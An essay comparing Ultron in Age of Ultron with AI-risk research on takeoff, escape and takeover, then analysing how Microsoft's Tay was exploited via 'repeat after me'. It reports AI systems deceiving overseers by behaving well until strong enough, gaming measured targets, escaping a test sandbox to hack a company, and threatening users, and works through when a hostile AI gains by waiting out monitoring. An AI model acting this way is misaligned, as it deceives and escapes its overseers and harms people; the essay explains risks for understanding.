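The scene with the arms dealer Ulysses Klaue shows both sides of Ultron's character within a few minutes. Ultron needs vibranium, a rare metal, and pays a fortune for it when it could have taken it by force. An AI that cared only about results might well pay too. But when Klaue remarks that Ultron sounds like Stark, Ultron cuts off his arm, apologises, and goes on shouting about Stark.

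At this stage, Ultron wants to drop a city on the Earth like a meteor so that the survivors will become stronger. Asked what happens if they fail to improve, it answers, "Ask Noah." It isn't acting out of hatred and cares a great deal how people turn out, but its ideas about how to help them are monstrous. An AI that wanted paperclips would not care whether humanity was making progress.

In the last act, Ultron's actions no longer fit the instrumental reading. It kidnaps one of the Avengers, largely because its allies have left and it wants somebody to talk to. When the battle is lost, Vision has shut it out of the internet and its spare bodies are nearly all gone, so any agent that valued its goal would run. Ultron instead steals a jet and shoots at the Avengers and the people around them from it.

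Whedon intended this. He told *Empire* magazine that Ultron was "not a creature of logic" but a robot who was "genuinely disturbed" (interview in SlashFilm's *Joss Whedon Explains Ultron As A "Genuinely Disturbed" Robot*). Ventura also called Ultron insane and unstable. In an interview that East Idaho News published, Whedon said that Ultron was a character and "not just a tidal wave" because it had weaknesses and needs and cared what people thought of it. He added that a film about a tidal wave can be great, but it is a different kind of conflict.

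The machine that Yudkowsky and Soares describe is much more like a tidal wave that can plan, since it would kill people without hating them. So the usual complaint that Hollywood gives AIs human emotions is unfair to Skynet but mostly fair to Ultron. The first half hour or so of the film does contain the idea that researchers care about, which is that a machine may pursue its assigned goal in a way its makers didn't intend. Whedon then shifts the focus to Ultron's resentment of Tony Stark, his creator, because that makes a better story.

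### Models that learn from human writing

Ultron's family quarrel has aged better in one respect than the researchers' correction of it. Researchers rejected malice because they saw no way for it to get into a machine. Eden called the sudden appearance of human emotions in an AI an unexplained event that one could safely ignore, and Yudkowsky likewise objected to malice that arose from nothing. That was reasonable when they were picturing a program written from scratch to pursue a goal.

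Marvel attributes Ultron's hatred to the Mind Stone, the gem in the sceptre, and to Stark's own brain patterns. A 2015 essay in The Daily Beast argues that Ultron receives an instruction from Stark, tries to interpret it by going through his emails and conversations, and extrapolates a hatred of Stark and everyone else from the self-loathing it finds there. The gem is not to blame, since the heroes use the same gem to make Vision, who is kind. The essay concedes that the film doesn't work this out very plausibly.

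The Ultron story is closer to current practice than the paperclip argument as a description of how an AI might come to sound hateful. In pretraining, language models learn from plenty of contemptuous writing. A model that can continue a bigot's rant or a villain's monologue could also adopt a persona that talks the same way. Developers try to make such personas unlikely in post-training but do not always succeed. For example, researchers who trained models on insecure code found that some began to say that AIs should enslave humanity.

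A model can voice contempt without having a goal, just as an actor can play Iago without being a danger to anyone. A model that writes a murderous speech on request may do nothing further. The worry is that a persona will persist while the system has tools to act with. If an AI agent deletes a company's files because the character it is playing would do so, the harm to the company is the same even if the agent feels no real resentment.

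The correction therefore needs a modest change. It is still true that a system can do enormous harm without wishing anyone ill, and people who wait for signs of hatred will miss that. But malice, or a working imitation of it, is no longer only a cartoon fear, because a model can learn it from ordinary training data. Models can learn sympathy the same way, since people have also written many kind and sensible things. This is a large part of why some researchers are more hopeful about language models than about the machines Bostrom imagined.

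The two dangers would also look different to observers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an indifferent superintelligence to hide its plans until nobody can stop it, because warning people would lower its chances of success. A model that has slipped into a hostile persona may reveal its hostility in its first reply, as Ultron does at the party.

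## How Ultron gains power, and what the story of one rogue machine leaves out

Tony Stark loses control of Ultron in one evening. He leaves J.A.R.V.I.S. running tests on the program from the sceptre and goes to a party. Before the last guests have left, Ultron has woken up, got into the internet and taken over Stark's robots. Within days it has an army and a plan to cause extinction, but it then loses a battle to six superheroes and their allies. Researchers who expect dangerous AI would find some of these steps plausible, but they would expect others to take longer and would not expect a battle.

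### Ultron's evening and the speed of takeoff

Ultron's awakening surprises its makers, and Stark protests afterwards that they were nowhere near success. Real models also surprise their developers, but training a large model takes weeks or months, and developers can test it along the way. The danger also doesn't depend on a machine waking up, since it could pursue a goal competently without being conscious.

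Researchers call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence *takeoff*. A fast takeoff would last days or weeks, and a slow one would last years, which might give governments time to respond. The usual argument for a fast takeoff is that AI could improve AI, and each improved version would be better at making the next improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good called this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that progress need not pause at the human level. One of its examples is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from scratch and could beat any human player after three days. Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because every game ends with a clear result and the program could play millions of games against itself, while an AI that does research has to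 wait for experiments.

By late 2026, people arguing about takeoff had measurements to use. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks their *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. It was about one hour in March 2025, and METR's original plot showed it doubling about every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended the plot with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. At four months per doubling, the horizon grows eightfold in a year but only about 0.6 percent overnight.

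A computer can check the answers to most of the tasks behind these figures. Models did worse on work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

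Good's loop is about AI research in particular, which METR also examined. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate is shaky, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

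Doubling the pace of AI progress may be a bigger change than it sounds next to Ultron's rise in one evening, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) A model's ability grows through more computing power for training and through better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. To double the total to four units while computing power still adds one, methods must advance three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so going three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she then raises to roughly ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally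 report a twelvefold gain. Cotra writes that if the speed-up keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two claims that this extrapolation combines. The first is that AI will soon do all of the research by itself, which he now thinks is much more likely to happen early. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating even if the supply of computing power stays fixed. The doubling at Anthropic shows that a shortage of computing power for experiments has not stopped the loop so far. A shortage could still stop it later, and Davidson calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

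Google's evidence from October points the other way. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on a new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI had taken over some components of the work. Six weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that he did not claim the process ran on its own. The two statements are compatible if AI speeds up many pieces of the work while people remain the slowest part. Kavukcuoglu also had reason to speak well of the company's progress, since he had just released four models in about five weeks.

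None of this resembles a machine becoming superhuman in one evening, as Ultron does. But the Anthropic figures make a takeoff of a year or two more plausible, and even that would finish before most legislatures had passed a law about it.

### Escape through the internet, and robot bodies

In the film, Ultron lives in the internet, and when one of its bodies is destroyed it turns up in another. A real frontier model is a huge file that needs racks of specialised chips to run at a useful speed, so it could not hide on a household device. It would have to steal or rent suitable computers, or stay on its developer's machines and act from there. Even in the cloud, it would run in physical buildings that need electricity, though finding the right building in time might be hard. James Barrat overlooked this dependence on hardware when he said in 2015 that nobody could unplug an AI in the cloud.

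This kind of break-in has now happened. In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, denies that this makes them a rogue AI and argues that people should distinguish what the models did from what the system around them permitted. That distinction is fair, since the models were taking a hacking test. But they attacked a real company, which did not learn for days whose AI was responsible.

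Ultron's robots mostly serve to give the Avengers enemies to fight. Ultron gets more done by paying the arms dealer for his metal. It also makes a human scientist build it a better body, although the Avengers steal the body before Ultron can use it. An AI that could pay, deceive or threaten people would not need to build robots to get physical work done.

Robots would matter later, because power stations and chip factories need constant maintenance. A machine that killed everyone before other machines could do the repairs would soon stop running, so an AI that planned ahead would need people until then. Sceptics can take some comfort from this, but it would only give such an AI a reason to wait and wouldn't make it friendly.

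### A battle that people can win

PopMatters' *Cars That Will Kill You*, an essay on the film, complains that Ultron's ambitions are small for a superintelligence and concludes that Whedon made the villain weak on purpose because the film is really about the team. People who worry about AI object instead that Ultron starts a fight it could lose.

Some invented numbers show why they find this odd. Suppose a hostile AI would have a 20 percent chance of winning if it attacked today and a 90 percent chance in a year, when it has more copies, money and influence. Suppose too that people have a 30 percent chance of discovering its intentions in the meantime and shutting it down. Waiting then gives it a 63 percent chance of success (0.7 × 0.9), about three times its chance if it attacked now. So it behaves well while it waits, and by the time it acts, people have little left to fight with. Ultron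 instead announces its plans on its first evening, speaking through a broken drone. On this view, the film understates the danger because it leads its audience to expect a war in which people can fight back.

The same calculation can favour an early attack. If the chance of discovery were 80 percent, waiting would succeed only 18 percent of the time, and the AI would do slightly better to attack at once. Good monitoring might therefore lead to a premature, clumsy rebellion that people manage to put down, a little like the one in the film.

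Sceptics dispute the 90 percent figure because it rests on the assumption that intelligence turns into power. Among people the link is weak, since the cleverest do not run the world. To take over, an AI would also need facts it could not work out by thinking alone, such as how a particular army would react or whether a new weapon works. It would have to learn these through trials in the physical world, which take time and which somebody might notice. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, also expects people to fight back with other AIs that are just as powerful and on their side.

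The film supports Franzen here. When Ultron goes looking for nuclear launch codes, J.A.R.V.I.S. secretly keeps changing them, and Vision later locks Ultron out of the internet. Without those two, fighting Ultron's robots would have achieved little. But the Avengers could not have known that Vision would be kind when they switched him on. Franzen's defence has the same weakness, because it needs some of the powerful systems to be reliably aligned, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

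The comparison with clever individuals also understates what researchers mean by superintelligence. According to Mentat's *DeepMind argues against the singularity*, a Google DeepMind position paper reserves the term for systems that outperform large organisations of people. Such organisations plainly do have power. The paper considers a sudden leap to that level unlikely, though it says that "runaway acceleration cannot be ruled out". The sceptics are probably right that a brilliant program with no money, machines or allies could not conquer anything on its first day. But people are giving AI systems access to all three, so what happens over the following years matters more.

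### Losing control without a villain

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a slower failure in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like". He thought the picture of a powerful, malicious AI taking its makers by surprise was probably wrong, and he described two alternatives.

In the first, developers train systems toward things they can measure, because that is easiest. A city that wants less crime can measure reported crime, but a system trained to reduce that figure might prevent burglaries or might discourage people from reporting them. A company can measure whether customers say they are satisfied, and an adviser can measure whether clients feel well informed. At first the measures work and everyone benefits. When one goes wrong, people notice and add another to correct it. As the systems improve, they get better at producing good figures by any route, including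 by influencing what people think of the results. Human judgement gradually has less influence over where society goes, without a rebellion or any one day when it is clearly time to raise the alarm.

In the second picture, some systems do come to seek influence. Such a system benefits from behaving well during training and afterwards, because good behaviour keeps it in use, so tests of behaviour may fail to weed it out. Many such systems could end up running parts of the economy. Then a war, natural disaster or big cyberattack causes disruption, some of the systems stop cooperating, their failure causes others to fail, and people cannot regain control. This ending is as violent as the film's, but no single machine like Ultron causes it, and the systems need not share a plan or even have been in contact beforehand.

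A sceptic of the first picture can point out that societies have always relied on bad measures. Schools teach to the test and hospitals manipulate their waiting-list figures, and voters and journalists eventually catch some of this. In Christiano's story, however, the AI gaming the measure keeps getting cleverer while the people checking it do not. Whether AI tools could help the checkers keep pace is an important open question.

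People readily hand power to machines. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), points to guided missiles, to the trading algorithms that contributed to a 2010 crash that wiped out more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes, and to Dead Hand, a Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterstrike if the country's leaders were dead. He also doubts that anyone could just switch off a harmful AI once it mattered to enough people, and asks whether a society could switch off Facebook. In the film the whole world wants Ultron gone, but a system that earned money for shareholders and answered a company's phones would have people defending it.

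### When the machine obeys

Nielsen's main argument goes further and treats the rebellion as a side issue. Deep knowledge of nature can be used for good and ill, he says, and people cannot have only the good uses. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. A superintelligence would speed up discovery enormously, and might find what he calls a recipe for ruin, a cheap and easy way to kill most of humanity. Nick Bostrom calls the idea that such recipes exist the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. If it is true, even a perfectly obedient AI is dangerous, because someone will eventually ask it for such a recipe.

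Nielsen's example of such a person is a member of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons, and they killed dozens of people. Nielsen fears that AI would supply the competence that groups like this have usually lacked.

From this Nielsen concludes that the picture of a rogue machine does harm, partly because people who find a rebellion implausible dismiss the whole danger. Daniel Weld came close to doing this when he told the Motion Picture Association that he worried more about biotechnology than about hostile machines. On Nielsen's account, Weld's concern about biotechnology should have made him worry about AI, since AI could put dangerous biotechnology within reach of many more people.

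The other harm comes from people who take the rebellion seriously and so work on controlling AI. Christiano developed a method of training models on human ratings of their answers, which made ChatGPT polite enough to sell. ChatGPT's success then helped start the current AI race. Nielsen thinks much alignment work similarly makes AI safer in the short run but brings the dangerous capabilities closer.

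This second charge is harder to accept than the first. If nobody can control a superintelligence, rules about who may use it achieve nothing, so alignment is at least part of any solution. Nielsen grants that keeping control might help but objects to treating it as the whole problem. The sceptics' best reply, in his view, is that humanity usually deals with the dangers of new technology as they arise and would have AI to help. He answers that institutions may not adapt fast enough, and recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen's case still rests on a guess about nature, since nobody knows whether a cheap recipe for ruin exists or whether defence against it would be possible.

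Franzen makes a simpler case for putting people first. He is less afraid of AI killing everyone than of "my fellow humans using AI to kill and harm one another." One of his reasons is that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it. This contradicts the orthogonality thesis, so he would need an argument against that thesis. But his conclusion can hold without that reason, because there are certainly people with bad intentions and so far no hostile superintelligences.

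Developers plan for both misuse, where the user is the adversary, and misalignment, where the AI is. A Google DeepMind paper summarised by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 407* treats these as separate categories, alongside accidents and structural risks, which come from conflicting incentives. Christiano's first picture roughly belongs in the structural category. Misuse and misalignment need different remedies. A company can reduce misuse by restricting who gets access and monitoring what they ask for, but this does nothing about a model whose own aims are wrong. Restricting a powerful system to a few trusted people also makes those people very powerful.

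*Age of Ultron* opens with misuse. The Avengers raid a fortress where the terrorist organisation Hydra has been using the sceptre to develop weapons and give two volunteers superpowers. Once Ultron wakes up, the story moves away from what people might do with the same technology.

### Stark as a developer

The film is most realistic about why and how Stark builds Ultron. He is frightened by a vision of his friends lying dead after an alien invasion, and he wants to build a defence for the whole world. He has three days before Thor takes the sceptre away. He tells only Bruce Banner, because he doesn't want to argue with the rest of the team, so nobody else checks his work.

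Stark's peacekeeping program is a safety measure that produces a disaster, and parts of that story are familiar from the AI industry. Many people joined the leading AI companies because they feared what AI might do in less careful hands. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Nielsen believes that many of the people who work on alignment at those two companies have made extinction or something as bad more likely, though he adds that he has never hoped so much to be wrong.

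Secrecy works differently in practice. The companies announce what they are building and hide how they do it. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Yet it did let outsiders in, and they were free to disagree with it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Nobody outside Stark's laboratory had the chance to say anything of the kind about Ultron. (Microsoft's trouble with Tay was different again, and had more to do with a failure of foresight.)

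Stark has no competitors, so if Banner had talked him out of building Ultron, there would have been no Ultron. Managers at an AI company who are deciding whether to stop know that rivals may carry on, investors want their money back and customers can go elsewhere. The film leaves these people out, so it can present the disaster as the result of one man's hubris.

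## What went wrong inside Tay

Microsoft has not published Tay's code, training data or conversation logs, and it never described the system's architecture. Outsiders have only the posts, many of which the company deleted, and a few paragraphs of official explanation. Microsoft blamed an attack that exploited a vulnerability. Much of the press reported that Tay had learned racism from the people who talked to it. Stephen Merity, a machine-learning researcher, argued that Tay was toxic before anyone talked to it, because Microsoft had built it from badly filtered text. The three accounts differ mainly on when the hateful material entered the system.

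### What Microsoft built and tested

Microsoft said on Tay's About page, quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*, that the bot's main source was filtered public data. In Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee wrote that the company had also built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested the bot before opening it to the public.

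Tay's replies showed some filtering. Asked about Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014, Tay gave a safe, prepared answer. It also condemned Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in video games, in almost the same words each time. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) therefore overstates the problem in claiming that Tay had no filter on what it learned or said. WGBH's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) makes a narrower complaint that fits the posts better. It says that developers usually stop chatbots from repeating words such as "Hitler" and "genocide", and that Tay apparently lacked that safeguard.

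Microsoft promised that Tay would get smarter with use, which could have meant only that it would remember facts about each user. CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* reported at the launch that Tay could record a user's nickname, favourite food and relationship status to build a simple profile. A bot can do that without changing how it answers anyone else. For one user's abuse to affect Tay's replies to strangers, the system needed *online learning*, meaning it had to keep updating itself from conversations while in use.

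Whether Tay could quickly repeat one user's words to another depends on its architecture, which is unknown. Merity guessed that Tay was a recurrent neural network, which composes a reply word by word, like a conversational model that Google had described. The blog Ftrain assumed that it stored pieces of users' messages and rearranged them. An anonymous commenter who claimed to have worked on an early version called it a search engine. A system of stored phrases could reuse a user's words almost at once, whereas a neural network would first need further training.

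### "Repeat after me"

Lee did not name the vulnerability, but it was almost certainly the "repeat after me" command. When a user wrote that phrase, Tay replied that it would try, then posted whatever the user sent next. The user could take a screenshot of only that last post, which made the words seem to be Tay's own.

Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, pieced together the timing on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). A thread about Tay opened at 11:00 on launch day on 4chan, an anonymous message board known for trolling. For nearly six hours its users threw abuse at the bot, more or less at random, and Thomas saw no sign that this had poisoned it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the command. Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan. (Thomas gives no time zone.)

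Lee called this a coordinated attack. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, doubted it, since people don't need a plan to send a chatbot rude messages. But there was some organisation, both in the instructions on 4chan and in an anonymous post on a similar board, 8chan, which asked others to help educate "this poor e-youth", as quoted by the podcast Malicious Life. An open invitation and instructions that anyone could copy seem to have been enough.

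In his apology, Lee admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack", which suggests that Microsoft had not tested enough against trolls. Thomas thought the failure was more basic. He guessed that engineers had added the command early in development, when they were the only people talking to Tay, and that nobody removed it. Ordinary quality assurance before release should have caught it. On this view, Microsoft could have prevented the problem without foreseeing malice, by listing what the bot could do and asking whether the public should have access to each item.

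Thomas then looked for the origin of the command. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he inferred that Tay used rules from ALICE, an old open-source chatbot, or from something similar. His evidence is weaker than the title suggests, because Tay echoed users who said "repeat after me" and neither version of ALICE he found did. One set of ALICE rules produced a refusal to play word games, and a live version produced only three dots. ALICE's command for echoing a user was "repeat this".

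The argument about testing doesn't depend on ALICE, but it assumes that an engineer wrote the command as a rule. Thomas believed this because he thought the kind of AI that makes conversation was bad at following orders. That was reasonable in 2016, but today's language models can do both, and they will repeat a sentence on request even though nobody wrote a rule for it. Microsoft has never said whether Tay repeated sentences because of a written rule or without one.

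### Posts that nobody dictated

Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who helped to expose the command, thinks it explains nearly everything that went wrong with Tay. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), he says he analysed tens of thousands of posts and found that the objectionable ones were "almost always" dictated. He compares Tay to a shop's card reader that still accepts the test card. But he published only a small sample, which he describes as non-random, so readers cannot check the proportion.

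Others who went through the posts found exceptions. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) attributes many of the nastiest posts to copying but gives several that nobody had asked Tay to repeat. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, for example, Tay gave a muddled answer that called Hitler the inventor of atheism. Thomas at first suspected that the press had relied on trolls' screenshots with the command to repeat cut off. He then found the Gervais exchange in Google's cache, with no command before it, and accepted that Tay had produced the answer itself.

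Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a teaching text from the University of Texas, describes a harder case. A user suggested to Tay, with some hedging, that Jews were behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Tay soon posted the accusation without the hedging. This looks like learning, but Tay might simply have been rephrasing the user's message. The accusation is also a common conspiracy theory, which Tay's original data could easily have contained.

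The surviving examples fall into four groups.

| How the post arose | Example | What it implies about learning |
|---|---|---|
| A user dictated it | Racist slogans after "repeat after me" | Nothing, since a tape recorder could do the same |
| Tay agreed with a leading remark | A user insisted that Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, was a man | Tay responded to the current conversation, which requires no lasting change |
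| Tay answered a neutral question | It denied the Holocaust when asked whether it had happened | The material was already in the system, but the post doesn't show since when |
| A user's claim came back reworded | The accusation about 11 September | Learning from users is possible, and so are older data or simple rephrasing |

Nobody has published a count for any of these groups. Even if Ottenheimer is right about the proportions, the posts Tay produced itself could still matter, because it was posting about 100 times a minute. At a hypothetical rate of one in a thousand, 96 of its 96,000 posts would have been offensive without a user dictating them, enough to make headlines. Moderators would have struggled to read every post at that speed.

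A list of banned words would have stopped many of the dictated posts but missed some of the others. Tay answered a question about the Holocaust by saying, in a few ordinary words, that it was made up, and added a clapping emoji. A filter has to check the question as well as the reply to detect the Holocaust denial.

### Merity's case that Tay was toxic from the start

Merity, in *TayAndYou*, looked at where Tay's replies came from. One that seemed witty duplicated a tweet from a month earlier. He wrote that most of the replies that drew attention for being clever or offensive were almost exact repeats of old messages. This is called *overfitting*, where a model memorises its training examples instead of learning more general patterns.

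Google's researchers had trained their own model on film and television subtitles, and when they asked it what was immoral, it replied that having a child was. The answer fascinated journalists, but Merity points out that the program was in effect producing random film quotes. He thinks people made the same mistake with Tay, believing that a mind was being corrupted when a machine was repeating other people's tweets.

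If a reply matches a tweet from February, before Tay launched, launch-day trolls can't have taught it to Tay. Such a match is better evidence of where Tay's replies came from than anything Microsoft has released. Reuse of older tweets would also explain why neutral questions got vile answers, and why Tay contradicted itself. Within 15 hours it had denounced feminism and declared its love for it, and had praised and insulted Jenner, as a system drawing on thousands of authors might.

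But Merity shows only one matching pair, and it is a joke, not hate speech. He doesn't say how many replies he checked, and short tweets also resemble each other by chance. He claims only that Tay may have done no online learning, and he accepts that the echo command made everything worse. The picture captions also made things worse. They drew on a small stock of remarks, so a user could keep trying photographs until Tay paired a flattering remark with the wrong face.

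### Xiaoice, Tay's second launch and Zo

Microsoft's experience with Xiaoice gave the company false confidence. Lee explained that the Chinese chatbot's success had made Microsoft wonder whether a similar one would appeal to people in a very different culture. Motherboard noted that Xiaoice had never faced the kind of abuse Tay met on Twitter. Malicious Life added that Xiaoice operated behind China's internet controls, where an organised trolling campaign was unlikely.

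That makes Xiaoice's record poor evidence that the design was safe, since an unsafe design may not fail if nobody tries to exploit it. The comparison also doesn't prove that Twitter's users caused the different outcomes, because the two bots had training text in different languages and perhaps different rules, and any of these differences could have mattered.

When Tay accidentally came back online on 30 March, it malfunctioned without trolls provoking it. It posted complaints that users were too fast, and because these included its own username, they appeared in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Tay was most likely replying to itself, with each complaint triggering the next. The fact that a test could reach the public account fits Thomas's diagnosis of careless engineering better than Microsoft's claim of an attack.

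Microsoft was more cautious with Zo, which it launched on the messaging app Kik instead of Twitter. Zo steered away from politics and religion, and if a user persisted, it sometimes said it was better than them and left the conversation. But it still told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was violent, in a conversation about healthcare. A bot that refuses to discuss religion when users raise it can still raise the subject itself. The remark also suggests that this kind of chatbot could produce prejudice without a crowd sending it prejudiced messages.

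### Whether the internet taught it to hate

Microsoft itself supported the popular account. In a statement on 24 March, quoted by The Verge, the company called Tay a machine learning project and said that "as it learns", some of its responses were inappropriate and reflected the interactions people were having with it. The next day Lee described an exploited vulnerability instead. The first statement deserves some weight because the people who wrote it presumably had access to the engineers, but it was a hurried press statement and did not include an explanation of what Tay had learned or how.

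Alex Kantrowitz of BuzzFeed News said in a radio interview carried by WCLK (2016) that as people put more terrible things into Tay, "it started to take on that personality." But Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* said it was unclear how much Tay had learned, since users had goaded it into many of the remarks.

The more confident version has since entered the technical literature. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, treats Tay as a case of *data poisoning*, in which an attacker corrupts the data a system learns from. According to its entry, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, the echo command skewed Tay's dataset, and Tay then repeated the abuse to innocent users. The entry gives no example of such a user. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) also presents Tay as a lesson in guarding against data poisoning, and *Chatbot Deployment Considerations*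 states that Tay added the dictated phrases to its vocabulary.

Thomas also made that claim on the day he published his analysis, but withdrew it within hours. He had searched for dictated text that Tay reused later and found none, and he is the only one of these writers who reports such a search. He didn't have Microsoft's logs, and his search was short, so he could have missed examples.

Chatbots can certainly learn abuse from their users, as the popular account of Tay says. Thomas quotes a developer whose bot became casually racist a day or two after he switched it on. He used the logs to trace its new hostility toward Asians to one vitriolic user. After some months of talking to other people, the bot had improved, though it still had relapses. Microsoft could run the same check on Tay by finding a phrase that one user introduced and seeing whether Tay repeated it to people who had never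 used it. It could also compare Tay's answers to the same neutral question in the morning and in the evening. If the company has done either, it hasn't published the result.

So the record supports "the internet" much better than "taught" or "hate". People online dictated many of the worst posts and had probably written much of the text behind the rest. Tay may also have picked up racism from its users during the day, but this is unproven. Nothing in the posts points to a settled attitude that could be called hatred. If Merity is right about the training data, Microsoft employees chose what Tay learned from the internet.

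## Whether Tay, Sydney and Grok are examples of misalignment

Tay did things Microsoft did not want, and some people would call it misaligned for that reason alone. In the stricter sense, a misaligned system aims at something other than what its makers intend, and there is no evidence that Tay aimed at anything. The distinction matters because alignment researchers study systems with the wrong aims, and if Tay merely malfunctioned, it may be irrelevant to their subject.

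Two later chatbots make the question easier to answer. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users and told a journalist that it loved him. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, praised Adolf Hitler on X (formerly Twitter). Both ran on language models far more capable than Tay, and there is better evidence about what went wrong with them.

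### Five ways to describe a chatbot's failure

Suppose a shop's chatbot gives a customer a 90 percent discount that the shop never authorised. The bot may be *misaligned* if it can work out what the shop's rules allow but puts pleasing the customer first. It may *lack capability* if it cannot interpret the rules. The customer may be *misusing* it, for example by having it write fake vouchers to sell. There may be a *security flaw*, such as a phrase that switches the bot into a staff-only mode. Or the shop may have been *negligent* and released the bot to the public without testing it.

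More than one of these descriptions can be true at once. If a burglar walks in through an unlocked door, the burglar has committed a crime and the owner has still been careless. But the descriptions imply different remedies. Making a bot more capable would solve a lack of capability, but if the bot is trying to please customers, it will only help the bot find more discounts to give them.

Lack of capability is a good explanation for Tay's behavior. Tay could say that the Holocaust was made up without any sign of knowing what the Holocaust was, and a system that doesn't understand a sentence can't reject it because of its meaning.

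Misuse, Microsoft's own first description, covers the posts that users dictated but not Tay's answers to neutral questions.

The "repeat after me" command was a security flaw only in a loose sense. An attacker normally has to get past some barrier, but anyone could use this command as it was. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity but no safeguards against people determined to abuse it, according to an extract in Daring Fireball's *Microsoft Disables Teen-Mimicking Chat Bot After It Started Posting Racist Tweets* (2016). If so, Microsoft left out a barrier that Tay needed, which is closer to negligence. Of the possible descriptions, negligence also covers the most of what happened, including the accidental second launch.

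The case for calling Tay misaligned is weaker, but it has some merit. Tay's design led it to produce the sort of replies that people write on Twitter, but Microsoft wanted replies that would charm young adults. Mickey's enchanted broom has a similar mismatch between what it does and what Mickey wanted. However, the broom keeps working to make sure the cauldron is full, while Tay did not pursue any goal from one post to the next.

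### The LessWrong debate of 2016

Readers of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the risks of advanced AI, argued about Tay in a 2016 thread called *What can we learn from Microsoft’s Tay, its inflammatory tweets*. One commenter compared Tay to a wolverine with a Chinese flag painted on it. The wolverine will bite anyone who pokes it, the commenter argued, but a country that fears the Chinese army should not respond by investing in muzzles. On this view, Tay and a superintelligence are both called AI but have little else in common.

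Another commenter gave the reasons. Tay was a parrot that manipulated words without knowing they referred to a world outside Twitter. It did not know what a Nazi was, and it had no goals concerning the world, so it did not even qualify as a stupid unfriendly AI. ("Friendly" was the forum's word for aligned.) Research on friendliness concerns superintelligences, which would understand the world. Someone asked whether a superintelligence would need to understand the world, since scientists have often got useful results from mistaken ideas. The commenter replied that accurate ideas tend to be more useful, and that it was hard to imagine a superintelligence that didn't know most people sleep at night.

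This is a good answer to anyone who treats Tay's insults as an early form of Ultron's contempt, but it depends on today's chatbots understanding less than the systems people fear. That gap has narrowed a great deal, as Sydney and Grok could both have explained accurately what a Nazi was.

One commenter asked what very religious researchers should conclude if their chatbot learned to blaspheme. Presumably they should conclude the same as Microsoft, that it was matching patterns in what people write. The example helps to separate how offensive an output is from what kind of fault produced it, since few people would have asked whether Tay was evil if the same fault had made it recite football scores.

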